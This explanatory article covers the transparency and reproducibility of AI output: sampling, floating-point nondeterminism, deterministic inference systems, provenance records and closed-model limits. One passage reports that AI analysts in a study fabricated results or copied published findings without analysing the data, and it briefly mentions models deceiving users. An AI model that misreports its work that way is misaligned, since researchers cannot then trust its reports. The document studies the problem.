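# Transparency and reproducibility of AI-generated output in AI safety and science

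## What it means for an AI output to be transparent or reproducible

An AI output is transparent when an outsider can find out and check what produced it, by what steps and for what reasons. It is reproducible when someone can obtain the result again. Researchers now use AI systems to label documents, analyse data, prove theorems and write whole papers, and AI developers use them to test other AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A growing share of the evidence in science and AI safety therefore depends on AI output. An output can be transparent, reproducible or correct without being either of the other two, though people often confuse these properties.

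### One data set, two answers

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeatedly gave AI systems the files of the American National Election Studies, a series of voter surveys that goes back to 1948. They asked whether people who watch more television news show a stronger link between the ideological label they choose for themselves and the policies they favour. Each run produced a report with code, an estimate and a verdict. Some runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported, and others that it was not. Even among the runs that passed a check for sound method, some estimates were positive and others negative.

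The core of such a system is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by choosing among them. The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token that could come next the model computes a raw score, the logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of being chosen as the report's verdict, "supported" with a logit of 2.0 and "unsupported" with a logit of 1.5. The probability of "supported" is 0.73 at temperature 0.5, 0.62 at temperature 1, and 0.56 at temperature 2. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, where by convention the program always takes the top-scoring token. Bertran and colleagues ran their AI analysts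 at temperature 1 so that chance would add to the variety. In the two-token example, two teams that each asked once at temperature 1 would get opposite verdicts 47% of the time, even if they did everything the same way.

Computers make these draws with a random-number routine, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of draws. Two teams using the same seed should therefore get the same tokens, although small differences in the arithmetic can still produce different ones.

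The survey example also involves more than one verdict token, because the system is an AI agent, a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a code interpreter. It opens the files, writes and runs code, reads the result and continues, so an early choice, such as which control variables to include, affects every later step. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced the disagreement among 150 agents to defensible choices of method. The prompt, the text that the user supplies, also matters. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents whose prompts gave them opposing prior beliefs often reported opposing conclusions.

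How far the teams can investigate their disagreement depends on the model. Anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. A closed model is available only through its provider's service, which hides the parameters and the surrounding software, and the provider may change or withdraw it. (Engineers call the running of a trained model "inference", which has nothing to do with the statistical inference in the report.)

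### Four senses of "the same again"

Under the strictest standard, another team reproduces a result only if its output is bit-for-bit identical, with every character of the new report matching the original. A system is deterministic if it always meets this standard when given the same model, set-up, prompt and seed.

A looser standard is that the distribution of results should be reproducible. If one laboratory runs the agent 200 times and 62% of the reports say "supported", another laboratory with the same data, code and model should find a similar share. With 200 runs on each side, if only chance separates the two shares, they will fall within about ten percentage points of each other in 95% of such comparisons. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, argue that social scientists should adopt this standard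 for language models, because any single run is one draw from a distribution. They add that critics tend to hold these models to a standard that older methods rarely meet, since two trained people working from the same codebook also label texts differently. The argument seems right for tasks where chance enters by design, but a researcher must pay for many runs and say in advance how close is close enough.

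The third team could also keep the data but use another reasonable model, another version of the same model or a reworded prompt, and see whether the conclusion holds. Or it could run a new survey to test whether the finding is true of voters in general or only of the original data.

Of these demands, requiring identical output is the strictest about the output but the least informative about the world. Gundersen points out in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD, that getting the same output from the same code and data on a different computer shows only that the result carries over to other computers. If independent researchers write their own code, collect their own data and still reach the same conclusion, the hypothesis deserves much more trust, even though nobody would expect their output to be identical.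 Comparing outputs bit for bit is still useful because it can reveal even small changes in the set-up.

Disciplines define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), "reproducibility" means consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" means consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, following a usage in political science, give the words nearly the reverse meanings. In 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped the definitions behind its "Results Replicated" and "Results Reproduced" badges to match the usage of other fields, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. A badge from April 2020 can therefore certify something different from a badge with the same wording from June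 2020. Gundersen concludes that reproducibility has no commonly agreed definition.

From here on, we use these words as defined in the second column below. "Reproducibility" by itself is the general term for whether someone can obtain a result again.

| What comes out the same | Word used here | National Academies | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits, from the same model, set-up, prompt and seed | determinism | reproducibility | replicability, by the older exact standard |
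| The same reported result or distribution of results, from the same data, code and model | replicability | reproducibility | replicability, by their probabilistic standard |
| A similar finding from the same data, under other reasonable models, versions, prompts or analysis choices | robustness | outside both terms | robustness |
| The same finding in new data | no single word | replicability | reproducibility |

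### Four things an outsider may want to see

To find out why they disagree, the two survey teams would probably begin by comparing the model name and version, temperature, seed, prompt and data files they used. Gundersen does not regard a computational experiment as fully documented unless the supporting software and hardware are also described, since both can affect the outcome. A provenance record is a stored account of these inputs, versions and settings, along with the steps that followed.

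The steps of an analysis need to be checked separately from the settings, because the analysis can be worthless even when the settings are in order. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some of their AI analysts had produced confident reports with invented results. Others had reproduced the published findings of a well-known study from training data without analysing the files. A reader with only the final report and the model's version number could easily have missed either failure. The researchers used a separate AI auditor to check the full transcript of each run, along with the code and intermediate outputs, and compare the reported numbers with what the code had computed.

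Suppose the transcripts show that one agent pooled all the survey years and the other did not. This tells us how their steps differed, but not why each model produced its choice. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, but this text may not match the computation that led to the answer. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) gave two criteria for a method of explanation. It should give the user enough insight into how the model makes its predictions, and it should be faithful to the model's underlying behaviour. An explanation can easily meet only one of these criteria.

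Transparency also includes disclosing that an AI system did the work, which a reader cannot tell from a regression table in a journal. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, recounts that a panel convened by the US National Academy of Sciences put "transparent disclosure and attribution" first among five principles for the use of generative AI in science. A sentence of disclosure does not include versions, steps or reasons, but without it few readers would think to ask for them.

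### Repeating is different from being right

An AI system's output can be replicable and still wrong. Gundersen mentions an image-recognition system that fails on some coffee mugs because their handles point in a different direction from others. If it is run on the same photographs with the same software, it will fail to recognise the same mugs every time, and its output may be identical to the last bit. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make the same point about language models used as measuring instruments. A perfectly stable set of labels can be systematically biased, and any statistical estimate based on those labels will then be wrong in the same way on every run.

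An output can also be easy to check without being reproducible. If a model is asked several times, at a high temperature, for two prime numbers that add up to 100, it may answer 3 and 97, then 47 and 53, then 17 and 83. There are six such pairs, and a reader can check any of them in a few seconds, so it hardly matters whether the answer repeats. Proofs and computer programs are often like this, because two different ones can both be valid.

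A complete log makes errors possible to find, but someone still has to find them. For example, a log may show, line by line, how an agent skewed a sample by dropping every respondent who had left a question blank, and a reviewer could still miss the error.

Repetition therefore deserves more weight when there is no other way to check the answer. The pair of primes can be checked without it, but there is no quick test for a judgement such as whether a politician's speech is hostile in tone, so agreement across runs, models and human readers is a large part of the available evidence.

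### Why scientists and safety researchers ask for it

Concern about reproducibility in science predates language models. *Research-grade AI* (Weech, 2026), written for the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, summarises a project in which 865 researchers tried to confirm published work in the social sciences. They could attempt to re-analyse 143 of the 600 papers sampled. They reproduced the reported results at least approximately for 74% of those 143 papers, and precisely for 54%. The success rate was highest where the original team had shared both data and code.

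In 2024 the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, published *Science in the Age of AI*, to which more than 100 researchers contributed. The report found that the black-box and often proprietary nature of AI tools was limiting the reproducibility of research done with them. Outside researchers who wanted to scrutinise an experiment lacked documentation and access to code, data and computing power, and did not understand how the tool had reached its conclusion. Among other remedies, the report suggested that funders ask for reproducibility checklists in grant applications, and that policymakers consider making industry-led projects release their benchmarks, training data and methods. In the Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), Alison Noble, the engineer who chaired the working group, compared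 AI systems to a scientific peer who can offer valuable insights, but said "you would expect to be able to verify them yourself".

Two years later, Noble sets much the same goal, writing that scientists have a responsibility to keep their standards of reproducibility rigorous as they adopt AI. She says practice falls short of this. Peer reviewers cannot check an AI model by reproducing it, so they rely on the authors' description. An opaque model also makes it easier for researchers to accept a wrong conclusion that matches their hypothesis. Weech reports that researchers still lack clear best practices for reproducible work with AI.

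Safety researchers came to the subject from a different direction. By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles, and outsiders had little means of telling whether the companies kept to them. After a workshop in April 2019, Brundage and colleagues, a group of several dozen people from universities, companies and policy institutes, proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", by which they meant falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. OpenAI_PLACEHOLDER

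The summary OpenAI published lists four questions that such claims should help answer: whether a translation service really protects a user's sensitive documents, how a regulator can trace the steps that led to an accident with a self-driving car, how an academic who lacks computing power can study large systems impartially, and whether a developer's competitors are cutting corners.

Brundage and colleagues treated reproducible results as one way to verify a claim about a system. For accidents, they turned to audit trails, which log the steps in a system's operation and possibly its design and testing. They pointed to the flight recorders on commercial aircraft, which capture several types of data every second. An investigator cannot rerun a crash, and rerunning an AI system might not reproduce the failure, so logging has to be in place before the failure happens. They also acknowledged that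 some important claims cannot be verified and that verification alone would not make developers behave responsibly.

More recently, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency is not enough to justify trust in the most capable systems, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, using procedures that are automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. This is narrower than the Royal Society's idea of openness, because it gives a few accredited outsiders the access that open science would give everyone. What an audit can establish also depends on how deep that access goes. Of the proposal's four levels of assurance, only the highest would let auditors rule out serious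 deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible. Even a sound audit can go out of date within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it.

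## Why the same prompt gives different answers, and how to make the answer repeat

A language model often returns different text for the same prompt, even with the temperature set to 0 or with a fixed seed at a higher temperature. These settings should make the sampling repeatable, but rounding makes the logits differ slightly from run to run, even on one machine with one version of the software.

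### How the order of a sum can change a word

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and calculates a token's logit as 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100. The exact answer is 0.8. Working from left to right, the computer gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again, and finishes at 0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101, and finishes at 1. If another token has a logit of 0.5, a model at temperature 0 will pick that token when the computer works from left to right, but the first token when the computer starts with the small numbers.

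Three digits is close to the precision used in practice. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 binary digits. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a rounding difference that changed an answer. At the 280th token, a logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another. That difference is the smallest step BF16 allows for numbers of that size, and it was enough to give a different token the highest logit.

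Most tokens are not such close calls. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. They then diverged quickly, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. For most requests, almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second.

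### Why the order changes between runs

Different answers to the same prompt are usually attributed to parallel threads. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, does thousands of small calculations at once. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the threads finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave a version of this explanation.

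In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, Horace He quotes their sentence and rejects its explanation. A race between threads matters only if the program uses an operation called an atomic add, and running a language model normally doesn't use one. The post includes a short test that anyone with a GPU can repeat. It multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times, and every result is identical to the last bit, even though the GPU works in parallel and in BF16.

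The other requests processed alongside a given request do change. To use the GPU efficiently, a server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together, so a busy server runs larger batches. GPU routines, called kernels, divide up their work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two cores and must add up rows of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If there is only one row, each core takes half of it, and the sum is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core can take whole rows, and the sum is ((a + b) + c) + d. With the numbers from the example above, again kept to three significant digits, the single row gives 0.4, while the same row in the larger batch gives 0. If this sum is a token's logit, a competing token with a logit of 0.2 would rank below it on a quiet server but above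 it on a busy one.

The load on the server determines the batch size, which determines the order in which numbers are added. A different order changes the logits slightly, and occasionally this changes which token the model picks. If the same requests arrived again in the same batches, the server would give identical answers, but users can't see or control what other people are asking. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the problem also occurs on chips other than GPUs.

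Batch size is probably the main cause of variation on most servers, but a laboratory that processes one request at a time still cannot assume that its outputs will repeat. Qi and colleagues sent one prompt repeatedly to a model on an H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, and got more than one text even though the prompt was alone in its batch and the temperature was 0. The variation stopped when they switched off the default routine for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. This is an exception to the post's claim that all the routines in a model's forward pass (the calculation that produces the logits) are deterministic when run on identical inputs.

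### A thousand identical requests

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

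This hardly matters in a biography, but it matters more when the text is a command. Qi and colleagues tested a model on 188 queries from a benchmark that requires calling software functions, and changed only the make-up of the batch. The model made a different function call in two of them, or about 1%. That is a small share for a single step, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one task.

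### Fixing the order of the sums

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to rewrite the routines so that they add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. Three operations in a language model involve long sums and need this change.

Normalisation, which rescales the numbers for each token, is the easiest operation to make repeatable. The routine processes each token on a single core, even when the batch is small and some cores sit idle. For matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation, the programmer divides the matrices the same way for every batch size. This is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library, according to the post.

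Attention is harder because the sum runs over all the earlier tokens. With a long text, one core would take far too long, so the routine has to split the sum. Ordinary routines cut the text evenly into as many pieces as it takes to keep the chip busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one time and a different number of pieces at another. The batch-invariant routine fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

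With these routines in place, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The timings in the post come from a separate test with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The open-source server program vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies in its default mode, 55 seconds in the deterministic version, and 42 seconds in the deterministic version with a better attention routine. The "61.5% slowdown" in later accounts is the increase in time from 26 to 42 seconds, which is equivalent to about 38% less output per second.

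Later that month the developers of SGLang, another open-source server program, added the routines to their software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of its three attention routines. In one test with 50 trials in each mode, normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs and deterministic mode gave one. SGLang also made sampling repeatable at temperatures above 0. It uses the user's seed to generate a random number for each logit, adds that number to the logit, and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed always gives the same pick. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this method picks tokens with the same probabilities as ordinary sampling.

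Estimates of how much repeatability slows a system vary widely with the model, hardware and workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's throughput fell by 24% to 36% on large offline jobs, in line with the developers' figure. Qi and colleagues found that replies took more than twice as long in vLLM's current batch-invariant mode. Gond and colleagues also showed that one request for a repeatable answer can slow its whole batch, an effect that is easy to miss in averages. They ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Because a batch shares its routines, all 11 had to use the slow ones, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

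### Leaving the fast routines alone

Several groups have since looked for ways to keep using the ordinary routines. They rely on the fact that, at a fixed batch size, most of these routines give a request the same result regardless of its position in the batch or what the other requests contain. This is because the order of the sums stays the same as long as the shape of the calculation does.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, lets the model generate tokens on the fast path and checks them afterwards. After a stretch of, say, 64 tokens, it recomputes the whole stretch in one pass of fixed size. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they first differ at the 40th token, it keeps the first 39, takes the 40th from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the model's stored intermediate results,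 because rounding differences in them could change a later token. Checking is fast because the GPU can process 64 known tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. Users turn the check on for each request. In the test with 11 requests, the server sustained 911 tokens a second.

CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, avoids the need for checks by controlling the shape in advance. A server handles a request in two stages, reading the whole prompt at once ("prefill") and then writing the reply token by token ("decode"). CoRun reads each prompt alone, then writes replies in a batch that is always 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. On three large models, this gave 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The advantage depends on having many requests. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded batch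 was larger than 64.

The two groups disagree about LLM-42. Gond and colleagues report that even when every request needed a repeatable answer, their system beat SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload and recomputed at most 11% of tokens. When Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-42 with all requests deterministic, it was slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In their tests, it discarded 18% of its tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, a design that sends each token through only some parts of the network. They suggest that a tiny rounding difference in such a model can send a token to a different part. The groups used different models and loads, and each compared a rival with its own system, so it is still unclear how the systems rank. It seems clear that LLM-42 suits a service where few requests need repeatable answers, and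 CoRun suits a large job where all of them do.

CoRun's own test of determinism compared only 32 prompts per model and generated at most eight tokens for each, while the replies about Feynman did not diverge until token 103. Zhao and colleagues also give a proof, but it assumes that the underlying routines behave as described.

BlockLock, the newest of these systems, keeps requests together in a batch but pads each one to a standard width so that its neighbours cannot alter the shape. In vLLM, this added only 5% to 7% to the average time. BlockLock works only if the operator uses the same batch size in all the runs being compared, and Qi and colleagues have not tried it on mixture-of-experts models.

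### Do the deterministic modes deliver?

Until recently nobody had written down exactly what a deterministic server must do. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, supply a formal definition. Fix a configuration W, meaning the model's parameters, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. For each token of a reply, record the pair (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the full set of logits, bit for bit, and y is the token. Call the sequence of these pairs for a request r its view. The system is deterministic if, for any two requests r₁ and r₂ in any two runs under W,

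same prompt and same initial sampler state ⟹ view(r₁) is a prefix of view(r₂), or view(r₂) is a prefix of view(r₁).

The sampler state includes the seed. The definition uses prefixes because one run may stop earlier than the other, and only the part that both runs reached can be compared. It isn't specific to batching, so it also covers every other shortcut a server takes to save time. It is also stricter than requiring the same text, since two runs can produce the same words from slightly different logits.

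Batch size is only one of the things a server may vary. It may also read a long prompt in chunks, with sizes that depend on how busy it is, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. It often uses different routines for text the model wrote itself and for the same text supplied in a prompt. Qin and colleagues tested all of these variations on the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the logits matched exactly. FA3 and Triton are alternative attention routines.

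| Server and mode | Model | Different batches | Prompt in chunks | Written v. read | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | Llama | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | Llama | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | Llama | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | Gemma | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
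| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | Gemma | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | both | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

On Llama, the production modes mostly work as named. On Gemma, they fail in every column, including the one for different batches, which the developers designed them to handle. Qin and colleagues traced some of the failures to Gemma's "local" attention, in which some layers use only a limited window of the preceding text. The FA3 routine uses the length of the longest text in the batch to decide whether to apply the window. That decision changes how it splits up the sums, so one user's long request can alter the logits for every request in the batch.

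Many of these logit mismatches would never change a word of the output, and Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch need not be a bug for the mode's intended purpose. Still, a researcher who tests a deterministic mode with one model learns little about how it will behave with another.

Vosti, their own server program, fixes its choice of routines for each model in advance and reuses stored results only after checking that the earlier text matches exactly. It passed all 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, 5,488 in total. The team also produced a computer-checked proof that neither scheduling nor the reuse of stored results can change a request's logits, assuming the compiler and the GPU work as expected. Vosti runs on only one GPU at a time. It generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but processes prompts more slowly. In a simulated series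 of agent sessions, it was slower overall than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

### Other chips and other number formats

All of the systems above are meant to give repeatable answers on one fixed set-up, but another laboratory will usually have a different one. Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters by running four open-weight models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes.

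The effect was largest for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, so one changed token can affect more of the text that follows. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation", which understates it. The test has 30 questions, so a standard deviation that large means the best and worst scores must have been at least six questions, or 20 points, apart. The length of replies also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's score had a standard deviation of only about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in the text. So most of the differences in wording cancel out in the score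 if the test is long enough. But a change of GPU could reverse a comparison between two models that is based on 30 questions and a single run.

The paper shows that the two most likely next words can have very similar probabilities. At one point where two answers diverged, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Storing and calculating with more precise numbers makes answers much more repeatable. In FP32 the model's AIME score was the same on all 12 set-ups, and only 2.2% of its MATH500 answers diverged. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

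LayerCast leaves small differences in the arithmetic between GPUs, but they rarely change a token. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran LayerCast's matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and the three did not all give identical bits in any of seven test cases. The researchers wrote routines that fix the order of every sum and avoid the specialised circuits whose rounding NVIDIA changes from one generation to the next. With these routines, all seven cases matched on all three GPUs, and the models ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. The guarantee covers matrix multiplications but not attention or normalisation, which could still differ.

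For researchers with enough resources, Yuan and colleagues instead recommend sampling many times at a temperature above 0 and reporting the average with error bars. They also tried to show that BF16 makes such averages less stable. With 16 runs on AIME, the DeepSeek model's average had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32, but with 64 runs the standard deviation was larger in FP32. Sixteen runs of 30 questions give only 480 answers, and chance alone can then produce a spread of up to about two points, so this part of the evidence is weak.

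### Is a repeatable answer worth paying for?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against determinism in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that one fixed output per prompt hides most of a model's distribution. In their example, a model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 as the next word of a recipe and "butter" 0.499. At temperature 0, a perfectly repeatable system would write "eggs" every time, and a reader would never learn that "butter" was almost as likely. Rare failures can be hidden in the same way. If a model gives a dangerous reply 1% of the time when it samples, a tester using temperature 0 may never see one, while 300 independent samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. Like Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, Joshi and colleagues prefer a stable distribution of outputs and stable meaning to bit-for-bit identical outputs.

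Joshi and colleagues are right about single runs at temperature 0, but their argument is about how to test a model and doesn't count against deterministic computation. With a seed for each request, as in SGLang, a researcher can draw 300 different replies and later reproduce any one of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues also accept that bit-identical output is very valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

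The other objections are harder to answer. The guarantee no longer holds when the hardware, software version or number format changes, so it is of little help to a reader who wants to repeat a published result five years later on whatever machine is available then. A deterministic answer can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that returned zero for every logit and the same token every time would still be deterministic. Users of closed models also cannot turn on any of these remedies. OpenAI has offered a seed setting but, as Joshi and colleagues note, promises only "mostly consistent" results.

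Determinism makes it easier to tell what caused a change in output. If a server always gives identical output for identical input, a programmer who sees a change after an update knows that the update caused it. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that appear only with particular combinations of requests, which are very hard to find if the output is changing anyway. Determinism also helps auditors, because an exact match is a much simpler test than a statistical one, and an outsider can check a provider's output by rerunning it. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a model with a trillion parameters by reading it, so the only audit available is to confirm that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. He wants this for the making of the model as well as for its use, which is a much more demanding standard.

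Determinism has its most concrete benefit in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer is scored, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one program writes the answers and another adjusts the parameters. Because the two programs round differently, the second adjusts a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a training run that ignored this difference collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed to the last bit, but it also did with a standard statistical correction for the mismatch, so determinism is not the only solution. LMSYS showed that whole training runs can repeat by producing identical curves in two separate runs with Qwen3-8B. This lets a researcher change one setting and attribute any difference in the result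 to that setting.

The overhead is therefore hard to justify for most everyday uses, and LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode is worth using for those purposes, provided that the input is the same each time. Cooper and colleagues found that their input was changing because the template that wraps each prompt for the Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight sent the model a different prompt. In the worst case, this made 37.6% of the prompts give different outputs on different GPUs, which looked like a hardware problem until they held the date constant and none of the outputs differed.

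## Recording which model, settings and steps produced an output

Cooper and colleagues could trace their puzzling results to the date because the template of an open-weight model is a file that anyone can read. Providers of closed models usually add text to each prompt too, but users normally can't see this text or find out when it changes. It is one of several things affecting an output that only the provider knows.

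### What someone needs to know to repeat an output

Vilhuber (2024), in *Reproducibility in an AI World*, describes trying to rerun a small package of scripts that the economist Anton Korinek published in 2023. Vilhuber is data editor for the American Economic Association's journals and has experience of more than 1,700 such packages. This one didn't list the versions of the software libraries it needed, so he installed current ones, and the script stopped because OpenAI's library no longer supported a command it used. He switched to an older version of the library, but his request then failed because his account had no credit. When the script finally ran, it prompted GPT-4 for 20 points about AI and inequality. The new list and Korinek's original both began with jobs lost to automation, but the new one included points about agriculture and hate speech that the original lacked.

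The script specified a dated version of the model, gpt-4-0613, so the model name had not changed. The new list could have come from randomness in sampling, rounding or a change to OpenAI's service, and an outsider can't tell which. Vilhuber regards most of the other obstacles as ordinary software problems that AI magnifies. Of 8,280 packages from about 20 leading economics journals, only 31% had a single script that runs all the others in order.

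He advises researchers to record the exact versions of the data, the libraries and the model, to keep the prompts and intermediate responses, and to fix the seed where possible. How much of this they can do depends on the model.

| What to record | Open-weight model on the researcher's own computer | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | A hash of the parameter file | The name in the request, any name in the reply, and the date |
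| Hidden instructions | The template around the prompt, which is readable | Usually undisclosed |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and all others | Only those that users can still set |
| Tools and retrieved documents | Tool versions and copies of the documents | Whatever the service returns |
| Software and hardware | Library versions, number format, type and number of GPUs, batch size | Rarely disclosed |

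A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character in the file changes the hash. For retrieved documents, the record must include the text itself, because a web page may have changed by the time someone follows the link.

### Closed models as scientific instruments

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies which kinds of research these gaps rule out. It describes three problems for findings that should still hold the next time someone runs the model.

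A model's name may not keep referring to the same system. Providers update models, sometimes without announcing it, and some services adjust their answers to a user's past conversations. Providers also withdraw old models, after which nobody can repeat the research done on them. A model can also behave differently under the same name if the provider changes the hardware or quantises the parameters (stores them with fewer digits to save memory).

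A closed service contains more than a language model. It may include a hidden system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), filters, web search, a calculator or several models. Researchers therefore can't tell how much of the service's score to credit to the model, which is called the credit assignment problem. For example, a service that beats another at arithmetic may have a better model or just a calculator.

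The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns only text, which is too little for many tests. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a story in which a camper without a pillow stuffs an old sweater instead. To test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water" as the stuffing. The text output might contain neither word, since another word may be more likely. Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve this, because the number it writes isn't guaranteed to reflect the probabilities it computes.

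Their conclusions for each research goal are as follows.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible (an existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Produce candidate solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
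| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

The top two rows are the main exceptions. An existence proof needs only one case. If a closed model once translated a text to a certain standard, then some system can do it, even if the provider changes the model the next day. Existence proofs can still depend heavily on records, though. If a tester reports that a model once deceived a user, the saved transcript may be the only evidence that it happened. A solution that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof or a pair of primes that add up to 100, is right or wrong regardless of what produced it, even if every log is lost.

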